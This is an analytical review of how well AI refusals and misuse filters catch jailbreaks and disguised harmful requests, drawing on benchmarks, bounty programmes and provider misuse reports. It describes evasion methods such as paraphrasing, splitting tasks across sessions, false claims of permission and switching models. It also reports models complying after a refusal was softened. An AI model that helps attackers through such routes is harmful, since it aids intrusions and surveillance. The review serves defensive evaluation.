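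PromptGuard's result probably reflects the way Xin and colleagues added together its separate scores for jailbreaks and "prompt injection". *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PromptGuard, with default settings, flagged 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts and caught between 53% and 59% of jailbreaks, depending on the target model.

The harmless prompts in the table are also harder to classify than ordinary traffic. For example, a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved is paired with a harmful request for instructions on making a bomb. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts from two other collections, and GradSafe flagged 0.2%. Those rates may be too low, because curated prompts tend to look safer than what real users type. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals. When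 thresholds were set to flag 5% of a curated collection, the detectors flagged more than 5% of real users' prompts.

Llama Guard's normal setting is therefore probably close to the 1% false-positive rate at which Karne's copy caught only 15% of indirect requests. In Chang and colleagues' tests, three off-the-shelf filters that flagged between 0.1% and 2.2% of harmless prompts caught between 33% and 73% of jailbreaks. Only o3 and PromptGuard caught "almost everything", which looser settings can explain. But the other three still caught a much larger share of jailbreaks than Karne's copy did of indirect requests. Looser settings can't explain that difference, which seems to come mostly from the requests themselves.

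*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a benchmark by the AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports that several specialised filters on the market flagged anything inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed plainly worded harmful questions. Two of them, LLM Guard and PromptGuard, caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard did well against PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, but caught nothing when the request was in a simple encoding such as base64.

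A filter that recognises the form of an attack can still work well with refusals, because the model refuses the plain questions that the filter misses. But an indirect request has no template for the filter to recognise, and its wording may not trigger a refusal either.

Chang and colleagues' results also indicate whether successful jailbreaks are harder to catch than jailbreaks in general. On attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, Llama Guard 4 caught 72% of all jailbreaks and 65% of those that obtained a harmful answer. OpenAI's service caught 40% and 46%, respectively. Unlike in Karne's experiment, successful jailbreaks were not consistently harder to catch. However, Chang and colleagues chose ChatGLM3-6B partly for its weak safety training, so its refusals may have blocked few of the conspicuous attacks.

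Checking the answers as well as the prompts added little in that test. Llama Guard 4 flagged the answer in only 14% of the successful jailbreaks whose prompts it had missed, which raised the share it caught from 59% to 65%. OpenAI's service gained less than two percentage points.

### Whether attacks on stricter models are harder to spot

If strong refusals select for requests that filters miss, then attacks that succeed against stricter models should be harder to spot. Xin and colleagues remark that they saw this with two Llama models, which resisted most of the attacks. The successful ones tended to be "more stealthy" and had higher pass rates. This is the closest their study comes to direct evidence for selection.

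The tables behind the remark count both successful and failed attempts. A failed attack usually produces a refusal, which an output filter should pass. A model that refuses more will therefore tend to have a higher pass rate, even if successful attacks on it are just as easy for the filter to detect. The results for PAIR, with Llama Guard as the filter, show how large this effect can be.

| Model | Attack success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Outputs flagged | Attempts that passed both checks |
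|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 82% | 79% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 77% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 56% | 62% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 75% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% |

Llama Guard flagged 76% of outputs from Mistral-7B and 6% of those from Llama-2-7B. Most of that drop is because fewer attacks succeeded on Llama-2 (25%, compared with 94% on Mistral). If the filter had caught the same share of successful attacks on both models and flagged nothing else, it would have flagged about 20% of Llama-2's outputs (0.25 × 0.76 ÷ 0.94).

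The fall from 20% to 6% needs another explanation. Even if every flagged output from Llama-2 came from a successful attack, the filter would have caught only 24% of successes. On Mistral, only 6 of every 100 attempts failed, so at least 70 of the 76 flagged outputs came from successful attacks, and the filter caught at least 74% of successes. The filter was therefore less likely to flag the output of a successful attack on Llama-2 than on Mistral. For Llama-3.1, it caught at most about 69% of successes, so the difference from Mistral could be small.

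This may still not mean that the attacks were stealthier. GPT-4 classified each attack as a success or failure, and its mistakes matter more when real successes are rare. If it wrongly counted one failed attack in ten as a success, that would add less than one percentage point to Mistral's success rate but about eight to Llama-2's. A third of Llama-2's apparent successes would then be harmless outputs that the filter correctly passed.

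Comparing prompts is cleaner, because a later refusal can't change what the filter saw in the prompt. Llama Guard flagged more of PAIR's prompts on Mistral, the model that answered most often, than on any other model. Adaptation could explain this. PAIR stops when it succeeds but keeps rewording its prompts when a model refuses, and the later versions may be less open about the aim. But the pattern didn't hold across all the models. PAIR succeeded least often against the two Llama models, yet Llama Guard flagged more of the prompts aimed at them than of those aimed at the GPT models. The filter o3, unlike Llama Guard, flagged fewer of PAIR's prompts on Mistral (73%) than on either Llama model (89% each).

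Settling the question requires knowing what share of attempts both obtained a harmful answer and passed the filter. From the published totals, that share could be anywhere from 3% to 9% for PAIR on Mistral, and from 0% to 24% on Llama-2. Xin and colleagues report detection separately for successful and failed attacks only on Mistral, so their results can't show whether the stricter model leaked more harmful answers or fewer.

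### Classifiers trained for one kind of harm

Anthropic's best-known filters have a much narrower job than general-purpose filters, which have to recognise every kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.

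A model without refusal training then writes harmful and harmless requests and answers. These are translated, paraphrased and wrapped in known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks. The resulting training data resembles the data that narrowed the blind spot in Karne's experiment, since it includes harmful and harmless material in many wordings.

One classifier reads the prompt. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

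Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. About 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They had ten target questions, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so this result alone is weak evidence about a filter that a company could use.

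Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to block chemical weapons requests, with smaller classifiers, an expanded list of permitted content and new thresholds. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, on types of attack kept out of the training data. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

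These figures are the strongest evidence that filters can catch what refusals miss. The unguarded model gave harmful answers to 86% of the attacks, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 94% of those. That 94% is recall on answered requests, the measure on which Karne's monitors did badly. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also lower than Karne's 1%.

The test was easier in one respect, because the attacks combined known techniques and nobody was adapting them to this version. The researchers also chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset. False refusals were more common for people asking about chemistry than the average suggests.

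### What still got past the classifiers

Most of the best reports against the prototype used one of two strategies. Some attackers paraphrased the harmful question until it looked innocent. Others obtained very long answers, which gained points from the automatic grader because of their length. None of the successful reports used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful aim in plain view.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading, since many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied. This explains the long answers well, but it is less reassuring about the paraphrases, which resemble the requests that both defences missed in Karne's experiment. If a filter removes conspicuous attacks, one would expect innocent-looking paraphrases to remain.

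Cunningham and colleagues describe more serious gaps that Anthropic found in later testing. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. The original design was vulnerable because one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer.

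These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32% and 49% under two attacks of this type. An attacker who gets past both defences may therefore get a worse answer. But the gap between the two attacks suggests a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, and later used a low-compute activation probe as the first screen. The final system used the probe to send about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, then averaged the two scores with nearly equal weight.

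Paid attackers tested each version. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
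| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The reduction in computation is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of high-risk attacks are so small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such attacks, but even at that rate, chance would produce one or none about one time in nine. The guarded models and some of the target questions also changed between versions, though Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model mattered little.

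No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the paper. The bounty results therefore show that these filters make attacks slow and laborious, but not that they would stop a skilled attacker who optimised an attack against the filter itself.

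### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

Sharma and colleagues measured what their classifiers added by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their bounty programme against different combinations of defences. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the 14% to 2%, and adding the answer classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that had beaten the model's refusals.

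Refusal training looks almost useless in that comparison largely because the participants were attacking a model that already refused openly harmful requests, so they had little reason to send any. The classifiers in this test also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built with the improved method, did better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but nobody had designed attacks against that version.

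An off-the-shelf guard, WildGuard, added much less in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They put it in front of two models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and disguised harmful requests as programming tasks or formal logic, with 100 prompts per test.

| Model and disguise | Prompts blocked by the guard | Attack success without the guard | Attack success with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming task | 28 | 57% | 48% |
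| InternVL3, formal logic | 30 | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral, programming task | 28 | 60% | 44% |
| Pixtral, formal logic | 30 | 51% | 31% |

WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. It blocked 28 to 30 prompts each time, so between a third and two thirds of its blocks appear to have prevented a harmful answer. Most of the rest stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. When Zhang and colleagues let WildGuard read the original request instead of the disguised one, it blocked 98 of 100 and attack success fell to 1%. So it could recognise these requests as harmful, but the disguise hid most of them. This is evidence against the idea that a filter will usually catch an attack built to beat refusals.

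A filter can sometimes help even when it is the same model as the one it protects, because a model may answer a prompt that it would label harmful if asked separately. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful did better overall than the specialised filters, but the same models often answered questions that they had labelled harmful. The label and the behaviour didn't match on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large.

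A filter also adds more when it can read everything the model reads. Zhang and colleagues placed plainly worded harmful requests in images, which text-only guards cannot read. On Pixtral, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard and about as often with either of two text-only guards. A guard that could read images cut this to 2%. The same guard blocked 99 of 100 requests on Qwen3-VL-8B, but that model already refused nearly all of them, so the guard could reduce attack success by at most six percentage points, from 6% to zero.

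## The case that attackers take the cheapest route

Someone who wants a phishing page or a stolen database will try whatever takes the least effort and stop at the first thing that works. That might be claiming in one line to own the target, switching to a different model, or doing the step without AI. If these options are open, few attackers need to find wording that gets past both a model and its monitors, so the adaptation version of the claim would describe a rare kind of attacker.

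### What attackers typed

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store logs of users' prompts on the users' own machines. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of logs from people who had used such tools for attacks, fraud and hunting for software flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied.

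Claiming to own the target was one of the most common methods, and often nobody asked for proof. Other users said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose, or in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly called the work a contest, although the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras. The assistant took more than 4,200 actions for this operator over two sessions. A fraud operator saved the claim of permission in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

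Some attackers hid more than that by splitting risky work across sessions and files, or by describing it in neutral verbs. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus did both. They divided each campaign among more than a dozen narrow agents, none of which was given the whole aim. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

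Some refusals came too late. One user asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model had already built the basic tool when it began to resist, as signs grew that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs and meant to attack with them. The user then had to argue with the model over each repair, so the refusals still slowed the work down.

The operator mentioned earlier, who left a refusing model for an uncensored one, also lost a lot of time trying to persuade the first model to help. This person was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The uncensored model did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

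The models were inconsistent rather than uniformly weak. They often required proof of authorisation when a bug-bounty story looked doubtful. In a Portuguese-speaking operator's logs, the assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission, but in other conversations it accepted "my own server" as justification and went on to attack passwords.

### Who left the logs

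The attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. People who make that mistake are probably careless about wording too, while a group that encoded its requests would be more likely to clean up afterwards. The lack of encoding in this sample is therefore weak evidence about careful attackers.

The sample also consists mostly of cybercrime and security testing, where a claim to have permission is unusually believable. Biasini points out that models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. These people send many of the same requests as criminals. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a chemical weapon, so the same one-line claim should be less convincing there.

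Talos does not give the number of attackers in its collection or the share of requests that models refused. Its examples show that simple claims often worked, but not how often they failed. The logs are good evidence that models answered requests but poor evidence that monitors missed them, because a log on the attacker's machine can't show everything the provider saw. A classifier may have flagged the session silently, or a reviewer may have banned the account a week later.

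Attackers' laziness also may not be a fixed trait, because the least effort that works depends on the defences. If "I'm allowed to do this" works, they have no reason to try harder, and the logs will contain nothing more elaborate. If the model had kept refusing, these attackers might have given up, or they might have spent another five minutes on the wording. We can't tell which from logs of a period when simple claims worked.

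### Cheap wording can still be covert

The claim that monitors miss requests that models answer does not depend on attackers being sophisticated. Karne's indirect requests were only worded more softly, and every monitor still missed many of them. Neutral verbs make a request less explicit in much the same way. Splitting a task across several requests goes further, because it may leave no single request that contains the aim. Both methods take little effort, and both count as covert for a monitor that judges one message at a time.

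A user who claims permission, by contrast, can openly say which system to break into, and only their right to do so is in doubt. A monitor that looks for signs of an attack can recognise the activity, but it can't tell from the text whether the user owns the server. If it lets the request through, that is probably because the provider wants to serve honest testers. Training a guard on softer wordings wouldn't help with that, but checking who the user is might.

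The Talos findings are mixed. Some attackers claimed ownership or said they were working on a contest or bounty, which supports the view that real attackers don't bother to hide what they are doing. Attackers also used neutral verbs and split up their requests, which supports the view that refusals and monitors miss some of the same requests, and suggests that writing such requests takes little skill. Talos describes ownership claims as among the most common methods but gives no counts, so we don't know which group of methods is more common.

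### What providers saw

AI companies can see accounts, refusals and classifier flags, which Talos could not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, the model refused, the user softened the request and the model then helped, as the adaptation version predicts.

One operator was building a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude identified a document as material for political defamation and refused, but the operator negotiated cleaner wording and kept building the platform. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic wanted to score its staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged this, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept them. After Claude refused a request from an actor linked to Chinese local security organs,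 the actor prompted again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

The report gives a refusal rate for only one case, an Iranian group building malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's direct, openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work across later, smaller sessions. This is what surface-level refusal would look like in real use, but the evidence comes from one group, and Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests.

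Other operators had little need to reword their requests, because they looked ordinary from the start. Two Iranian surveillance units were refused when they explicitly asked for profiling and propaganda, but many of their requests for surveillance software went through. A network of dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions read like those of a normal companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. These cases fit filtering better than adaptation, because the requests' innocent appearance did not depend on an earlier refusal.

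The table shows how Anthropic came across some of these operations.

| Operation | How it avoided or got around refusals | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation, Malaysia | Softer wording after refusals | Internal detections |
| Radio propaganda, Central African Republic | Neutral labels after an objection | Tip from outside investigators |
| Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | Requests for ordinary-looking political posts | Tip from OpenAI |
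| Fake news, Bangladesh | Automated requests from 29 rotating accounts | Internal investigation |
| Guided weapons software, Yemen | Hidden purpose, work split across sessions | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work |
| Research to enhance the chikungunya virus | Refused requests sent to another company's model | Classifier blocked a grant application |
| Malware and phishing, Iran | Work split across sessions | Not stated |
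| Guidance on controlling citizens, China | Second attempt after a refusal | Not stated |

Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic found five through its own investigations, two through internal detections and two through outside tips. Four of the six weapons cases came from investigations into suspected weapons development, and for the other two Anthropic says only that it detected the activity. It does not explain what first alerted it to most of the cyber cases. Anthropic explicitly traces only the chikungunya case to a classifier blocking a request, though "internal detections" may well include classifiers.

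The monitors' record in these cases is mixed. Investigators needed tips in two of them, and investigators who look at a whole account have far more to go on than a text guard reading one message. Detection also sometimes came late. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys. The Yemeni group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many, but not all, of that group's requests.

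Company reports include only misuse that somebody caught, so they can't be used to estimate what share goes unnoticed. Anthropic says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. In its discussion of biology, it adds that overt malicious intent is often a sign of a less sophisticated actor. If that is right, the attackers who are easiest to find are also the least careful, and both the Talos logs and the company reports will make attackers in general look more careless than they are.

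A larger sample has the same weakness. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The analysis included only accounts with enough detail about their malicious activity to classify it, which favours users whose aims were easy to identify. In total, 560 accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and about 84% sought help with "defense evasion". That term means hiding from a victim's security software, so the figure is not evidence that these users hid their aims from Claude.

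The same analysis covers the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude Code carried out much of the intrusion by itself. The attackers chose the targets and broad direction. The model scanned networks, exploited a flaw, collected passwords and keys, and moved between systems, while a human directed the final removal of data. Guru and colleagues gave the group their maximum risk score of 100. Yet it used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and relied on open-source testing tools. It stood out because its software let the model chain these steps together.

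That supports part of the cheapest-route argument, because even this group got far with familiar techniques. But if a dangerous campaign consists of steps that medium-risk users also take, a monitor that scores each step separately is unlikely to single it out. Monitors built to detect split tasks try to catch such campaigns by looking across requests.

### Leaving for another model

An attacker whose request is refused can reword it, but can also switch models, which may take less thought. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding threat actors who seemed to use several models. A February 2026 update with the same title describes actors who use different models at different points in an operation.

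Using several models counts as displacement only if safeguards caused the switch. People also choose tools for what they do well. For example, a likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators, and it could have done so without being refused.

Some of Anthropic's cases meet that condition. The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its developers knew that their customers disliked being blocked, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. They later wrote an automated test that ran prompts Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude. Researchers on such a platform don't have to reword anything, and may not notice that a refusal was avoided.

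The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable by collecting the model's answers for training. When Fable's safeguards degraded the results, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Copying a model is a different kind of misuse from asking it for an attack, but the user faces a similar choice.

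Displacement can still reduce harm if it moves users to weaker models. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but biology classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that the models helped mainly with clerical work, study planning and data analysis, and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

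Using a weaker model is no disadvantage to an attacker if it is good enough for the task. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the platform used models running on local machines to write its intelligence dossiers. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform kept working.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its Mythos-class models in the period, apart from one case of copying. Strong safeguards may have deterred attackers or sent them elsewhere, or some users may have disguised their requests well enough to avoid detection. Fable was also available for only part of the period.

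For many attackers, the most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and that users can switch off any monitors. Citing outside data, it put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In the Institute's own tests, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months. If the general gap applied to cyber work, an attacker who switched to an open model would have been limited to tasks 50% to 70% as long. The loss may have been larger, because the Institute treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. Even so, someone who needs a convincing scam email loses very little by switching.

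### The price of a disguise

An attacker who keeps using a well-defended model has to weigh the time it takes to disguise a request against the quality of the answer. That quality is hard to measure because few people can judge whether weapons instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

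They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions in biology or mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's existing refusals, and reworded school mathematics problems so that they mentioned bombs or drugs. To check that unfamiliar wording wasn't itself the problem, they also made versions about unicorns and potions, and kept only the questions that the model got right in that form. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

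tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If J included refused questions, a jailbreak that rarely worked would seem to produce bad answers.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between methods. PAIR, which rewords requests automatically, reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from about 94% of problems right to about 8%. The researchers had told the rewording model to leave the question unchanged and alter only the text around it. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy only a little, as did further training to undo the refusals.

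Attackers also did not have to accept less accurate answers to get past refusals more often. Jailbreaks that worked about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, and none of the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by more than 26%. These models are now old. Testing on mathematics may also exaggerate the loss, since one mistake makes an answer wrong, whereas someone writing malware can run the code, see what fails and ask again.

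More importantly for this argument, Nikolić and colleagues did not test the plain softening that Karne used. This softening seems to make answers barely less useful, since Karne's annotators found that nearly all the sampled answers still met the original request. A claim of permission should also have little effect on answer quality, since it leaves the technical task unchanged. The large drops in quality come from disguises that interfere with the model's reading or writing, such as those that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores in Anthropic's tests.

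The effort needed to disguise a request depends on which easy methods the defences already block. If monitors miss soft wording, an attacker can get past them by rewriting a sentence. If they catch it, the attacker has to choose between a harder disguise and another model, and switching becomes more attractive.

Expert attackers can avoid most of the loss in quality. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and reports that these jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. *Trojan-Speak*, a 2026 study of attackers with fine-tuning access, also found almost no loss of ability, and found that activation probes substantially improved detection.

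Defences do slow experts down. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to invent a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

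However, biology is among the best-defended subjects, and the increase did not extend everywhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Easy methods therefore still worked for most kinds of cybercrime in 2025, which helps to explain why Talos found so little sign of effort in its logs.

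These hours are the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which attackers can then reuse. Seven hours is a long time for a person who wants one answer, but very little for a team that plans to use the method for months or a reseller that can offer it to many customers. The platform behind the chikungunya application already sold its users a way around regional blocks and refusals. On a service like that, the easiest route for an individual user can be a sophisticated method that somebody else has built.

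## Whether refusals and monitors fail together more than chance

Refusals and monitors give good protection together, even if each is mediocre, as long as they fail independently, but the monitor adds less than its own score suggests if they tend to fail on the same requests.

For two layers that receive the same input, the relationship is exact. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of harmful inputs on which each layer fails, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently. Then

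joint failure = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)).

Suppose each layer fails on 20% of harmful requests. The first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the square root is 0.16. If ρ is 0, both layers fail on 4% of requests. If ρ is 0.5, they both fail on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, three times as many.

The second layer still helps in the correlated case, letting through 12% of requests instead of the 20% that one layer would. It stops 40% of the requests that get past the first layer, compared with 80% if the failures were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer, but eliminates it only if the second layer catches nothing that the first one lets through.

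Correlation between failures matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add no protection.

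### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping that one program will work where another fails. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), which found that the programs' failures were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown that this can happen even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others.

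Suppose, for example, that half of all inputs are easy and neither program fails on them. On the hard half, each program fails 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each program then fails on 20% of all inputs. Both fail on 16% of the hard inputs, which is 8% of all inputs and twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. The correlation between their failures is 0.25, although the programs have nothing in common except their inputs.

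The wording of a harmful request can make it hard for both the model and the monitor to catch. The resulting correlation between their failures would be real and would let harmful requests through, but it would not show that the model and the monitor have the same internal flaw.

### The correlation between refusals and monitors

Karne does not report how strongly Gemma's failures correlate with each monitor's, but the study's counts and recall figures are enough to calculate it. Gemma counts as failing when it answers a request, and a monitor counts as failing when it doesn't flag the request. The first three columns of figures combine the indirect, direct and blunt wordings in equal numbers.

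| Monitor | Both fail | Expected if independent | Correlation, all wordings | Correlation, indirect wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19% | 8% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 14% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| WildGuard | 10% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 10% | 7% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Linear probe | 16% | 6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 15% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard | 16% | 7% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

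Refusals and monitors failed together more often than chance would predict, for all seven monitors. WildGuard's figures are close to those in the worked example. Gemma answered 22% of the requests and WildGuard missed about 20%. If these failures were independent, both would have failed on about 4% of requests, but both failed on about 10%.

For the text guards, much of the correlation comes from mixing requests with different wordings, and it falls by about half when all the requests are indirect. It falls much less for the two probes and Latent Guard. These three read Gemma's activations, so when softer wording weakens Gemma's internal signal of harm, it affects both the refusal and the monitor.

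The exact values depend on the mix of requests, and real traffic does not contain equal numbers of each wording. An attacker who adapts to the defences could also make the overlap larger or smaller.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this with adaptive attacks. They took 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark and tried to obtain each one from Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned open model from 2023, with seven safeguards around it:

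- a guard model that reads prompts and answers
- two activation probes, one at a middle layer of the network and one at an early layer
- a filter for text that a language model finds improbable
- a simple statistic that looks for odd tokens
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and returns a response from the majority

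They argue that people have confused three different quantities. Behaviour overlap is the extent to which an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each defence, using a new prompt for each defence. Prompt overlap is how often the same prompt gets past two defences, and is the only one the formula describes. Stack success is how often an attacker beats the whole assembled system. One can't be used in place of another. For example, two defences may both fail on a request for malware, even though each would have caught the prompt that beat the other.

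Attacks tend to succeed on the same easy behaviours, so two safeguards can fail on the same behaviours without sharing a weakness. To measure this baseline overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguards and compared which behaviours it obtained. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. Overlap between two safeguards' failures is evidence of a shared weakness only if their correlation is higher than that.

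No pair clearly failed together more than chance. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three estimates behind the baseline (0.564 to 0.658).

Most of the overlap came from differences in difficulty between behaviours, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the attack obtained each behaviour from the undefended model. Once they controlled for it, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards shared only the difficulty of each behaviour predicted a correlation of 0.487, 83% of the observed value.

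This does not rule out a weakness shared by refusals and monitors. An attack succeeded only if it got past the safeguard *and* Vicuna gave a harmful answer, so Vicuna's own refusals affected the results for all seven safeguards. "Difficulty" here is largely how firmly Vicuna refuses each behaviour, so controlling for it removes most of the effect of refusals. This tests whether the safeguards share anything beyond that effect, not whether monitors miss the requests that the model answers.

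### The guard model and the second attack

Only the guard model made a large difference, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% without safeguards to 3%. The aggregator reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards had no clear effect.

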